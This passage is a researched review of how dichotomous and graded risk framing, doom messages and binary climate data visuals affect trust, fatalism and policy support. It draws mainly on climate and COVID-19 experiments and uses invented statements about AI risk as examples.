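# Dichotomous and graded framing of risk and their effects on trust

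## Two ways of stating a risk and how their effects are measured

Dichotomous framing describes a risk as having only two possible outcomes or states, such as catastrophe or rescue, or safe or unsafe. Graded framing describes a risk in degrees, using probabilities, ranges or a scale of outcomes. Scientists, governments and campaigners use both when they warn or reassure the public about climate change, epidemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have run experiments on how audiences respond. The usual worry is that dichotomous warnings will make people give up because disaster sounds certain, and that the uncertainty in graded warnings will make the source seem incompetent or give people a reason to wait.

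A speaker can put the same risk in either way. Here are four statements about advanced AI, with invented figures:

- "Advanced AI will wipe out humanity."
- "Advanced AI will be safe, because engineers will fix the remaining problems in time."
- "There is a 20% chance that advanced AI will wipe out humanity."
- "There is a 5% chance that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, a 15% chance that it will cause a disaster that kills millions, a 40% chance that it will do serious damage from which societies recover, and a 40% chance that it will do little harm."

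The opening statement is a doom message, meaning a message that presents catastrophe as certain, nearly certain or the default outcome.

### What changes from one statement to another

An experiment that compared the doom message with the four-outcome forecast could not show which difference between them affected the audience, because they differ in the severity of the outcomes, the number of possible outcomes, and the stated certainty. For example, the doom message describes only extinction, while the forecast puts most of its probability on milder outcomes, so people who find the forecast less alarming may be reacting to its milder content.

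Uncertainty about a risk can also be expressed in words or numbers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told participants that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some participants also saw a numeric range, from 10% to 34%, while others saw a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Both additions express uncertainty, but only the range shows how much. The use of numbers may itself affect judgment, since Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts*, found that people give extra weight to the features of a choice that are presented as numbers, because numbers are easier to compare.

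The remaining variable is efficacy information, the part of a message about what people can do and whether it works. The rescue statement includes some (engineers will fix the problems), while the doom message has none. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came close to varying efficacy information alone. They gave two groups of Americans essays with the same frightening first paragraph about the virus. One essay went on to say that the virus was unstoppable and that the writer would rather let it run its course. The other argued that social distancing works, citing China and South Korea. The hopeful essay also appealed to togetherness, so the two differed in more than efficacy information.

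Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, distinguish equivalence framing, where two wordings are logically equivalent, from emphasis framing, where the speaker highlights some aspects of a subject over others. "A 20% chance of extinction" and "an 80% chance that humanity survives" are equivalent. The doom message and the 20% statement make different claims, so it is not a mistake to respond to them differently.

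Gustafson and Rice also distinguish several ways of expressing uncertainty. A speaker can admit a gap in knowledge ("although much remains unknown and more research is still needed"), give a probability or an error range, report that experts disagree, or note that any scientific finding may change with later research. The effect on credibility seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found a small positive effect for epistemic uncertainty (limits of knowledge) and a small negative effect for consensus uncertainty (disagreement among experts).

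"A 20% chance of extinction" is graded in its probability, which could take any value from 0 to 100%, but it has only two outcomes. Humanity dies out or it doesn't, and the other 80% covers everything from a flourishing future to a ruined one. The four-outcome forecast grades both the probabilities and the outcomes. A forecast can also grade the outcomes and leave out the probabilities, as planners do when they list several scenarios without ranking them. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) call this deep uncertainty in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*. Under medium uncertainty the speaker can rank the outcomes by likelihood but not put figures on them, and under shallow uncertainty the speaker can give the probabilities. Of the 413 experimental studies they reviewed, 288 dealt only with shallow uncertainty, so there is much less evidence on risks for which nobody can defend a number.

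A two-outcome description can also be the accurate one. A large asteroid on a path close to the Earth's will either hit or miss, and adding intermediate outcomes would make the forecast worse. If damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, a 20% chance of 100 and an 80% chance of 0 give an average of 20, the same as a certain loss of 20. Reporting only the average, or drawing a smooth range around it, hides the fact that damage of 20 will almost never happen in the asteroid's case. Whether middle outcomes are likely depends on the risk itself, and experiments on framing cannot settle it.

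### Why two categories come easily

People often sort graded information into two categories themselves. Matthew Fisher of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Keil of Yale University named this tendency the binary bias in 2018. *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes six studies. In one of them, 605 people read 17 claims about how two things were related, such as a medication and hunger. Some claims were strong and others weak. For example, one group of scientists had found that the drug made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then chose the rating that best summed up the evidence.

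Fisher and Keil compared these ratings with what they called an imbalance score:

imbalance = (strong + weak claims in favour) − (strong + weak claims against)

The imbalance score ignores the strength of the claims. Suppose ten claims report a doubling of hunger and seven report a fall to a quarter. The score is 10 − 7 = +3, which indicates more hunger. But the ten claims amount to ten doublings and the seven to fourteen halvings, so taking strength into account would indicate less hunger. Participants' ratings were associated with the imbalance score and with whichever claim they had read first.

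The same pattern appeared when the data came as bar charts, pie charts, dot plots or verbal descriptions, and when people judged menu prices or the carbon dioxide output of factories. JD Supra's *Understand the Binary Bias*, a commentary for trial lawyers, describes another test in which Fisher and Keil kept the average fixed but made some data sets top-heavy and others bottom-heavy. This change alone distorted people's perception of the average.

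Fisher and Keil suspect that people use this shortcut because it makes large amounts of information manageable. They also suggest that it may come from the control of behaviour, because many decisions that matter for survival, such as whether to eat something that might be poisonous, have only two options.

So readers may reduce a graded message to two categories. A reader of the four-outcome forecast could well come away with "probably fine" or "it might kill us all". But the participants in these studies were summarising evidence, not choosing between a two-category message and a graded one or rating whom they trusted. The binary bias is a reason to expect that people find two categories easy, but it does not show whether they believe the speakers who offer them.

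### Threat, efficacy and avoidance

The extended parallel process model is a theory of why a frightening message sometimes moves people to act and sometimes makes them turn away. Kim Witte proposed it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), arguing that existing theories explained why stronger fear appeals often persuade more people but not why some fail or have the opposite effect.

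In the model, a person first judges how likely the threat is to happen to them (susceptibility) and how bad it would be (severity). If either seems low, the process stops and the message has no effect. If both seem high, the person becomes afraid, and the fear leads them to judge whether the recommended action works (response-efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If both of these also seem high, the person takes the action to control the danger. If either seems low, they try to control their fear instead. They may ignore the information (which Witte calls defensive avoidance), deny that the threat is real, or reject the message as an attempt at manipulation.

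Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, give the example of a musical performance that encouraged women in rural Bangladesh to go to a free clinic for breast cancer screening. A woman who thinks she is unlikely to get breast cancer will ignore the message. A woman who thinks she may well get it, but has no time to go or doubts that screening helps, will be frightened and will probably shut the message out. A woman who is worried, believes in screening and can make the time will go. The first two women both stay at home, so a survey of behaviour alone would record the same result for both. Ferrara and colleagues consider the distinction between them the main advance on earlier theories, which grouped together everyone who did not act.

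Applied to the four statements about AI, the model implies that a believable course of action prevents avoidance, regardless of how many outcomes the message describes. The doom statement presents susceptibility and severity as being as high as possible and offers no action, which is the condition for fear control. The rescue statement lowers the threat, so people have no reason to act. The 20% statement leaves room for action but also lacks efficacy information, and a listener who hears 20% as "probably not" may stop at the first judgement.

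The evidence only partly supports the model. Ferrara and colleagues report that in a meta-analysis of fear appeals, a simpler model, in which threat and efficacy each add to persuasion, fitted the data better. The original model is also better suited to risks that one person can reduce by going to a clinic than to wars or pandemics, which nobody can prevent alone. Two of the chapter's authors helped extend the model to cover collective efficacy, the belief that a group can act successfully, in a study based on interviews with 400 people near a mission hospital in Namibia about caring for orphans and for people with HIV.

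### What the surveys ask

Fatalism is the belief that action will make little or no difference to the outcome. Hayes and Clerk measured it by asking people to rate 16 statements, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Attitudes to climate change risk*, an analysis of the UK population between 2012 and 2020, includes a similar item, "Climate change is beyond control, it's too late to do anything about it".

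The word "fatalism" has several meanings. *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish* cites a search that found 51 fatalism scales, and an analysis of the most common ones separated the belief that events are fixed in advance from a general feeling of helplessness. Answers also differed between statements within Hayes and Clerk's scale. Agreement that forces beyond one's influence control the spread of the virus averaged 4.06, about the middle of the scale, while agreement with often thinking "why bother?" averaged 2.35. A person can doubt their own influence and still think the effort worthwhile. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, use "fatalism effect" to mean a lower willingness to take precautions among people who believe the virus is more infectious. They therefore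 use the term for a pattern in people's willingness to act rather than for answers to a question about control.

Trust should be measured in two ways, as message credibility and as source trust. Message credibility is how accurate the audience judges the claim or number to be, apart from who says it. Kerr and colleagues asked, "To what extent do you think this number is accurate?", and averaged the answer with those to similar questions on whether the number was reliable and trustworthy. Source trust is how honest and competent the audience judges the person or body speaking to be. To measure it, Kerr and colleagues asked to what extent "the people responsible for producing this number are trustworthy". The questionnaire for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* includes a blunter item, "How much do you trust climate scientists?", with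 a slider from 0 to 100.

Trust in a figure can differ from trust in its source. A listener may think a wide range makes a figure less useful and still respect the agency that published it. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect of stated uncertainty on trust in the source. Only 37 of the 413 studies that Lammers and colleagues reviewed measured trust of either kind, while 330 measured how people perceive or understand uncertainty.

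Policy support is stated approval of laws or public measures against the risk. Hayes and Clerk measured it with the item "I support lockdown efforts aimed at reducing the spread of COVID-19". They averaged this item with statements about the person's own plans, such as keeping a distance from others, so their score mixes approval of a policy with private intentions and does not measure votes or observed actions.

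### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that assign messages to people at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the message. In Hayes and Clerk's study, people who had read a fatalistic essay became slightly more fatalistic than those who had read nothing, but the two groups did not differ in their support for measures against the virus. Across the whole sample, however, people who were more fatalistic were much less willing to support those measures (a correlation of −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Without random assignment, this correlation could have been mistaken for evidence that a fatalistic message greatly reduces support.

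Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if they stay intact. Hayes and Clerk recruited 1,025 people and analysed 851. Most of the others had failed an attention check, but 19 had failed questions about the essay, which the group without an essay could not fail. Because this affected only 19 people, the distortion is probably slight.

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages against the same control group and outcomes. Separate studies differ in their participants, tasks, questions and dates, which makes it hard to tell which message worked better. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) gives this as the reason for testing many strategies side by side. A control group can read nothing or something irrelevant. In the megastudy on climate scientists, the control texts include a history of neckties and the rules of baseball.

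In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that they cannot try twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts it before anyone knows the results. Well-known findings do not always replicate. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) retested three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuade people. They then ran a registered megastudy with 13,544 participants.

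Researchers report the size of an effect in two main ways. Where the outcome is a share of people, they use percentage points: if support for a law goes from 50% to 55%, it has risen by five percentage points, though by a tenth of its earlier level. Where the outcome is an average rating, they often use the standardised difference, d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ spread of individual answers

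The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), people who read a plain figure gave its source an average trust rating of 4.55. People who also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" gave 4.19. The gap is 0.36 and the spread was about 1.3, so d is about 0.28. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who read the caveat fall below the average of those who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. In a second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, source trust did not fall significantly.

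## Apocalyptic climate messages and their effects on belief, action and policy support

A highly cited argument against apocalyptic warnings about climate change rests on two small experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011 as *Apocalypse Soon?*. They proposed that people want to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and that news of terrible consequences threatens this belief. In their account, people protect the belief by denying or discounting global warming, which makes them less willing to act.

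### Dire and solvable endings

Feinberg and Willer first measured 97 Berkeley undergraduates' political attitudes, scepticism about global warming and belief in a just world. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* quotes one of the just-world statements: "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice". The students then read a news article that opened with data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Half the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut carbon emissions.

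Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith that science could solve the problem. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

The endings differed in efficacy information and in how much disaster they described. Feinberg and Willer did not vary the stated probability of disaster, so the experiment does not compare dichotomous with graded framing. It also cannot show whether the students reacted against the disaster described or the lack of solutions. Separating the two would take four articles: a dire one with solutions, a dire one without, and two milder ones that differ in the same way. The extended parallel process model also predicts denial when a frightening message offers no remedy. The just-world explanation adds a prediction about who will react most strongly,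 and the students' answers fitted it.

The other experiment kept the message the same and varied belief in a just world. In *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, Kaplan describes how 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half got sentences in which it often does not. Everyone then watched two videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. In one, a train speeds towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock while they describe the devastation to come. The volunteers who had unscrambled the "just world" sentences were 29% more sceptical than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. These percentages compare the groups' average ratings, not the number of people who became sceptics. The experiment compared how the two groups responded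 to frightening videos. Nobody watched a milder video, so it did not test whether frightening videos do worse than hopeful ones.

Both samples were very small. With about 48 people in each group, an experiment needs a standardised difference of nearly 0.6 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 22 or 23 in each group, the difference must exceed 0.8 for the same chance. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

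Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern and, with two colleagues, planned several replications with 6,860 people in total. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) call the original studies underpowered and add that public opinion has shifted since. They also describe the 2011 result more narrowly than the press coverage did. They now classify both articles used in the research as dire, one solvable and the other unsolvable. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, the dire and solvable article reduced scepticism and the dire and unsolvable one increased it. Neither effect appeared among people with a weak belief. On this reading, the 2011 paper showed only that frightening messages backfired for some readers when no solution followed, not that they backfire in general. The abstract describes the replications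 but doesn't give their results, so even the narrower finding remains unconfirmed.

### How far short messages move people

Feinberg and Willer also worked with Voelkel and colleagues on a registered megastudy of the ten most-cited climate messages. The team first ran five replications with 3,216 participants. In the main study of Americans that followed, six of the ten messages changed more than one of the attitudes the team named in advance, by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

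These figures cover the six successful messages together, with no separate estimates for dire and solvable ones. They are most useful here for judging the size of other reported effects. If the best-known messages in the field move attitudes by at most 4 points, a single frightening article is unlikely to move them much more in either direction, and a very large effect reported from a small sample deserves suspicion.

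*How to talk about climate change across political divides*, from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment, reports that messages about the scientific consensus did the most to increase belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but only by a few points. Jan Voelkel, the lead author, compares a short message to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but does not fix the problem. Willer advises environmental advocates to be realistic about what one short message can do.

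Another experiment came closer to isolating the effect of alarm. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), some of the 10,527 participants read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Others read the same message plus a statement that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis. The plain message substantially corrected people's estimates of how much scientists agree (d = 0.47). It raised belief in climate change only slightly (d between 0.06 and 0.10), barely affected worry (d = 0.05) and did not directly increase support for public action. The crisis version was as effective as the plain one.

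Calling climate change a crisis neither helped nor backfired. But "crisis" is milder than Feinberg and Willer's apocalyptic ending, and many people had probably heard the word before.

The early evidence that alarming messages help has held up no better than the early evidence against them. Chris Skurka and colleagues reported in 2018 that a threat appeal about climate change could make people see more risk and intend to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, later repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the main effects did not reappear.

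### A doom message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a doom message against ten other interventions and a control text, a passage from *Great Expectations*. Their analysis covers 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts from around the world had proposed the interventions, which included a statement of the scientific consensus, examples of successful climate campaigns, and writing a letter for a child to read in 2055.

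People in the doom group rated their emotions about climate change, such as hope, anxiety, helplessness and guilt, before and after reading a text with photographs. According to the text, climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and anyone who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It also mentioned cities that the seas "will drown" and other threats that were closer and "much more catastrophic". The wording closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 magazine article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells.

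The passage mixes certainty ("will drown") with possibility ("terrors are possible") and includes no probabilities or suggested actions. But it does not present action as useless, so it is better described as alarming than fatalistic.

The doom message increased willingness to share climate information on social media more than any of the other 10 interventions. It raised sharing by 12.1% compared with the control text, with a 94% probability that the true figure lies between 9.8% and 14.6%. It also increased sharing among people who generally did not believe in climate change.

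However, participants agreed to share a practical tip, not the doom message itself. The tip said that cutting out meat and dairy for two of three meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. The experiment therefore shows that frightened people were more willing to pass on a practical suggestion, which fits poorly with the idea that fear had made them give up. It does not show that frightening posts spread further. The result also excludes the third of the sample who did not use social media.

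**Belief.** Participants rated four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", from 0 to 100. The most effective intervention, which used examples of recent disasters in participants' own region to make climate change feel closer, raised belief by 2.3 points. *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by two of the tournament's leaders, reports that on average the doom message had no effect on belief. Average belief was already 85.7, which left little room for an increase.

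**Policy support.** In the tournament, the doom message had no average effect on policy support either, but it appeared to reduce support among people with low to moderate belief in climate change (0 to 65 on the scale). The letter to a future reader was the most effective message, raising support for measures such as carbon taxes and public transport by 2.6 points.

This is the closest the tournament comes to the backfire that Feinberg and Willer described. But Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief only after the message, then used a statistical model to estimate what each person would have believed without the intervention. The adjustments were small because the interventions barely changed belief, but the division into sceptics and believers is still an estimate.

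**Effort.** Finally, participants could have real trees planted by doing a dull task. On each page of 60 numbers, they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time. About half completed all eight pages, and the average was 5.2.

No intervention increased the number of trees, and four appeared to reduce it: the doom message, the letter to the future, the examples of local disasters, and an appeal to work together with fellow citizens. The letter and the appeal were not frightening, but all four took participants longer than the other interventions did. People who have already spent several minutes writing or rating their emotions may not want to spend more time sorting numbers.

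Vlasceanu and colleagues checked this by adjusting for the time each intervention took. Some of the negative effects remained, but five interventions, including the consensus message, now increased tree planting. The doom message did not. The researchers suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They did not include fatalism among their outcomes. The doom group rated its own helplessness, but the control group did not, so the two groups cannot be compared on that measure.

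Popular accounts of the tournament are less careful. In Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), members of the research team call doom messages "the absolute worst for motivating action" and explain that people withdraw when personal action seems futile. The article does not mention that the longer tasks left people less time for tree planting. In *Scientific American*, the tournament's leaders also write that the message reduced effort, without mentioning how long the message took.

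The tournament is the largest experiment on a doom message, but it cannot show whether doom reduces scientists' credibility, because the researchers asked about trust in climate research and the competence of climate scientists only in the control group. Its estimates of the size of the effects could also be biased. The researchers analysed only 59,440 of the 83,927 people who completed the study, excluding those who failed an attention check or the practice page for the tree task. Some of these checks came after the interventions, so a message that bored or upset people could have changed who remained in its group. Vlasceanu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of selection bias and had decided on the exclusions in advance.

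### The Inflation Reduction Act experiment

The tournament used general policies, but another experiment used a real law, the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which set aside $369 billion for climate measures. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans. Some read a plain description of the law, while others read a version that credited President Biden and Democratic leaders. Crediting the Democrats lowered support among Republicans and Independents, people who identify with neither major party. A preamble that the researchers called fatalistic also lowered support among Independents.

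The preamble called climate change "the defining crisis of our time" and warned that it "may soon outpace our ability to adapt". It listed disasters, food and water shortages, conflict and terrorism, and ended with the claim that "we are in the midst of a mass extinction of our own making". This is alarming but hardly fatalistic, since even the line about adaptation is qualified by "may". The description of the law also gave efficacy information, stating that its measures could help cut US emissions by 40% from 2005 levels by the end of the decade. The researchers link fatalistic messages to dread, a deep, lasting fear, but people can feel dread and still think that something can be done.

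Independents may have supported the law less because some lost hope, or because some disliked the message's tone and let that affect their view of the law. Tax credits for heat pumps and solar panels may also have seemed inadequate after a paragraph on mass extinction, in which case lower support would mean that people wanted more action. One of the survey's five statements addressed this directly, saying that the law does not do enough to reduce the threat, but the researchers excluded the answers because the double negative had probably confused people.

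The finding also concerns only one of three groups. If the preamble had no effect on anybody, separate tests of Democrats, Republicans and Independents at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant difference about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The finding does not fit easily with the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, where persuasiveness varied little across party lines. As in the tournament, though, the doom message reduced support among people who were not already convinced. A replication with more Independents is needed to tell whether the pattern is real.

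### Climate fatalism outside the laboratory

The worry about doom messages is based on polls as well as experiments. In 2022 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research reported that more Americans than three years earlier were pessimistic about the impact they could have on climate change. This doesn't quite measure fatalism, because someone can think that their own recycling hardly matters and still expect a carbon tax to work. The British survey item "it's too late to do anything about it" is a stricter test, because a person who agrees with it has given up on everybody's efforts.

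General support for climate action remains high, at least among people who take online surveys. In the 63-country tournament, support for climate policy averaged 72.2 out of 100, with a clear majority in every country. This suggests that most people have not given up, although people can approve of a policy and still doubt that it will be enough.

A survey that finds less willingness to act among fatalists cannot show that fatalism is the cause. People who do not want to pay more for petrol have a motive to decide that it is too late. Distrust of government could make people both doubt that climate policy works and refuse to support it. Hayes and Clerk's pandemic study shows how misleading such a correlation can be.

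In the tournament, too, a correlation between two outcomes could mislead readers about an intervention's effects. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees in all 12 groups. Yet the letter to a future reader, which raised policy support more than any other intervention, appeared to reduce tree planting.

Scientific American cites research in which climate distress, anger and anxiety accompany more climate action under some circumstances. This is also a correlation, and active people may be anxious because they spend so much time on the subject. But it counts against the assumption that a frightened public is passive.

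### Mann, Wallace-Wells and the case for alarm

The best-known dispute over doom messages is between the climate scientist Michael Mann and David Wallace-Wells. In his 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth*, Wallace-Wells described the suffering humanity will face if it does not deal with climate change. Mann has warned against "doomerism". He argues that such messages depress and demoralise the public, and that helplessness leads to inaction. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie makes a related point in the title of her book *Not the End of the World*.

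The leaders of the 63-country tournament give both sides too much credit when they conclude that Wallace-Wells was right because the doom message increased sharing, and that Mann was right because it reduced tree planting.

Mann argues that doom messages reduce action and that they do so by making people feel helpless. The tournament offers some support for the first claim, although the time people had already spent weakens that evidence. It offers none for the second. Policy support fell among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. People who doubt the problem have little reason to despair of solving it, and are more likely to have rejected the message as exaggerated. That would fit Feinberg and Willer's explanation, or the message rejection that Witte described, better than it fits demoralisation. This is still a drawback of doom messages, but the remedy would be different,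 because doubters may need a claim that sounds less like propaganda, while demoralised believers need to hear that something works.

Wallace-Wells can point to the sharing result, the largest effect in the tournament for which Vlasceanu and colleagues highlight a figure. If public discussion leads to political pressure, a message that gets people talking could matter more than one that moves private opinion by 2 points. But agreeing to pass on a tip about meat and dairy is a small commitment, and the same message did not raise average support for any policy. A defender of alarm has to assume that sharing later leads to something else, and the researchers did not follow participants for long enough to find out.

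Another defence is that alarm is meant for people who already agree. Keith Gaby, communications director of the climate section at the Environmental Defense Fund, made this case when Kaplan asked about the train video. He argued that strong messages have a place in activating supporters, and one of the fund's similar advertisements was aimed at Congress. The fund would have considered Feinberg and Willer's findings if it had been running a $50 million campaign to change sceptics' minds. The tournament results partly fit this defence, because the loss of policy support did not extend to firm believers. But tree planting fell across all levels of belief, which gives less support to the idea that doom activates believers.

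The two sides may also be talking about different messages. "This will be terrible if we do nothing" leaves the outcome open, while "It is too late" does not. Mann's argument is most plausible for the second message, but most of the experiments used something closer to the first. In climate research, Feinberg and Willer's dire article came closest to testing a hopeless message, if one accepts their later description of the problem as unsolvable in that article. The pandemic essay that called the virus unstoppable was a more direct test, and it did not reduce support for protective measures.

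*Problem-oriented or solution-oriented?* (2026) reviews similarly mixed findings on climate narratives. Stories about catastrophic loss can make climate change more salient and, under some conditions, raise concern and the intention to act, but they can also leave people feeling helpless or alienated.

A more recent megastudy suggests that messages about the benefits of collective action might work better than either doom or reassurance. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured climate advocacy, such as joining a group, signing a petition or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to a member of Congress. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in winning the Inflation Reduction Act, and told readers that taking part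 would make them happier. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This is well above the 1 to 4 points that Voelkel and colleagues found for attitudes, although the outcomes are too different for a strict comparison.

This is good evidence for efficacy information about collective action, but the message also promised emotional benefits and had participants write about their own experiences, so the effect can't be credited to efficacy information alone. The result is also not evidence against alarming messages in general. Another of the most effective messages, which also worked among Republicans, was urgent but implied there was still time to act. It warned that pollution was spoiling America's sacred landscapes and that people must fight it "before it is too late".

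### A trial of climate doom and drastic policies

In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, a registered American trial, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) set out to test whether a gloomy picture of the future makes people support drastic policies, which the earlier experiments had not tested. They planned to recruit 10,000 respondents through the polling company YouGov. One treatment gives people the IPCC's projections of climate impacts. The other adds projections of economic and population growth to these. People who expect climate change to leave the world poorer than today may learn from the second treatment that scientists' projections also include growth.

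The researchers predict that both treatments will increase support for moderate measures, such as labels or modest carbon taxes. They expect the treatment that describes only the impacts to leave support for drastic measures, such as bans on fossil fuels, unchanged, and the one that adds growth to reduce it. If they are right, correcting an overly bleak view of the future would weaken support for the drastic action some campaigners want. Mann and Wallace-Wells do not raise this possibility in their argument, where they discuss only the danger that doom leads to too little action.

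Respondents in the trial also choose whether to keep a real cash bonus or use it to reduce emissions. The researchers scheduled the treatments for the last two months of 2025 and the end of the trial for January 2027. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists the trial as "in development" and contains no results. Even a sample this large may miss effects of the usual size. For a yes-or-no outcome, the comparison between the impacts treatment and its control group can reliably detect only differences of about 4.4 percentage points or more, which is slightly more than the best of the most-cited climate messages achieved.

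## Climate data shown as two states or as a continuous trend

Climate records can also be dichotomous, such as whether a lake froze over each winter, or graded, such as each winter's average temperature. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) found in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* that people think climate change has affected a town more when they see its lake record than when they see an equally strong trend in its temperatures.

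The idea came from Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, searched newspaper archives and interviewed residents about skating on Lake Carnegie. She told the environmental magazine Grist that people had noticed they could skate less often but did not necessarily connect this to climate change.

### The lake-freeze experiments

In the experiment described in SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, American participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group then saw a graph of each winter's average temperature from 1939 to 2019, while the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two data sets with matching correlations, so the trend over the years was equally strong in both. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected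 the town, how much its temperature had changed, and how much the frequency of freezing had changed.

The lake group rated the impact at 7.5 on average and the temperature group at 6.6. Across 799 participants, the standardised difference was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of the lake group gave a higher rating than the temperature group's average. The standardised difference is several times the effect that the scientific consensus message had on belief in climate change in 27 countries, but the outcomes measured are very different. Few participants probably had an opinion about Townsville beforehand, so a single graph could easily influence their ratings.

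The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperature graph to make the warming obvious. It also appeared with real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere that are at risk of losing their ice. SciComm Bites reports that this test had 235 participants and that the average ratings were 7.8 for the lake records and 6.7 for the temperatures.

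However, the two groups saw different facts as well as different kinds of data. Both had read about the skating, but only the lake group saw data showing it disappear. Losing a pastime is an impact on a town, whereas a warmer winter is a cause of impacts, so people may reasonably give the lake record a higher rating whatever its format. In Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers accept that emotional connection or lower mental effort could have played a part. The lake group's higher estimate of temperature change is harder to explain this way, although people who have seen no temperatures can only guess how much warming it takes to keep a lake from freezing. Comparing a chart of ice thickness with a chart of ice or no ice would separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

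### Why yes-or-no data can look sudden

Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake record looks like a sudden change. In a follow-up, they asked 398 people whether they noticed a changepoint, a moment when the pattern in the data clearly shifts. Among those who saw the lake record, 73% noticed one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year it occurred. In both groups, people who noticed a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher, though this is only a correlation.

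The team's computational modelling also pointed to an illusion of sudden change. The idea is that people read a gradual shift in yes-or-no data as a change in the rate, but put the same shift in continuous data down to ordinary variation. Here is an invented example, in which a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below −1 °C:

| Winter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
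|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (°C) | −2.3 | −3.3 | −1.5 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Lake | ice | ice | ice | ice | ice | ice | open | ice | open | open | open | open |

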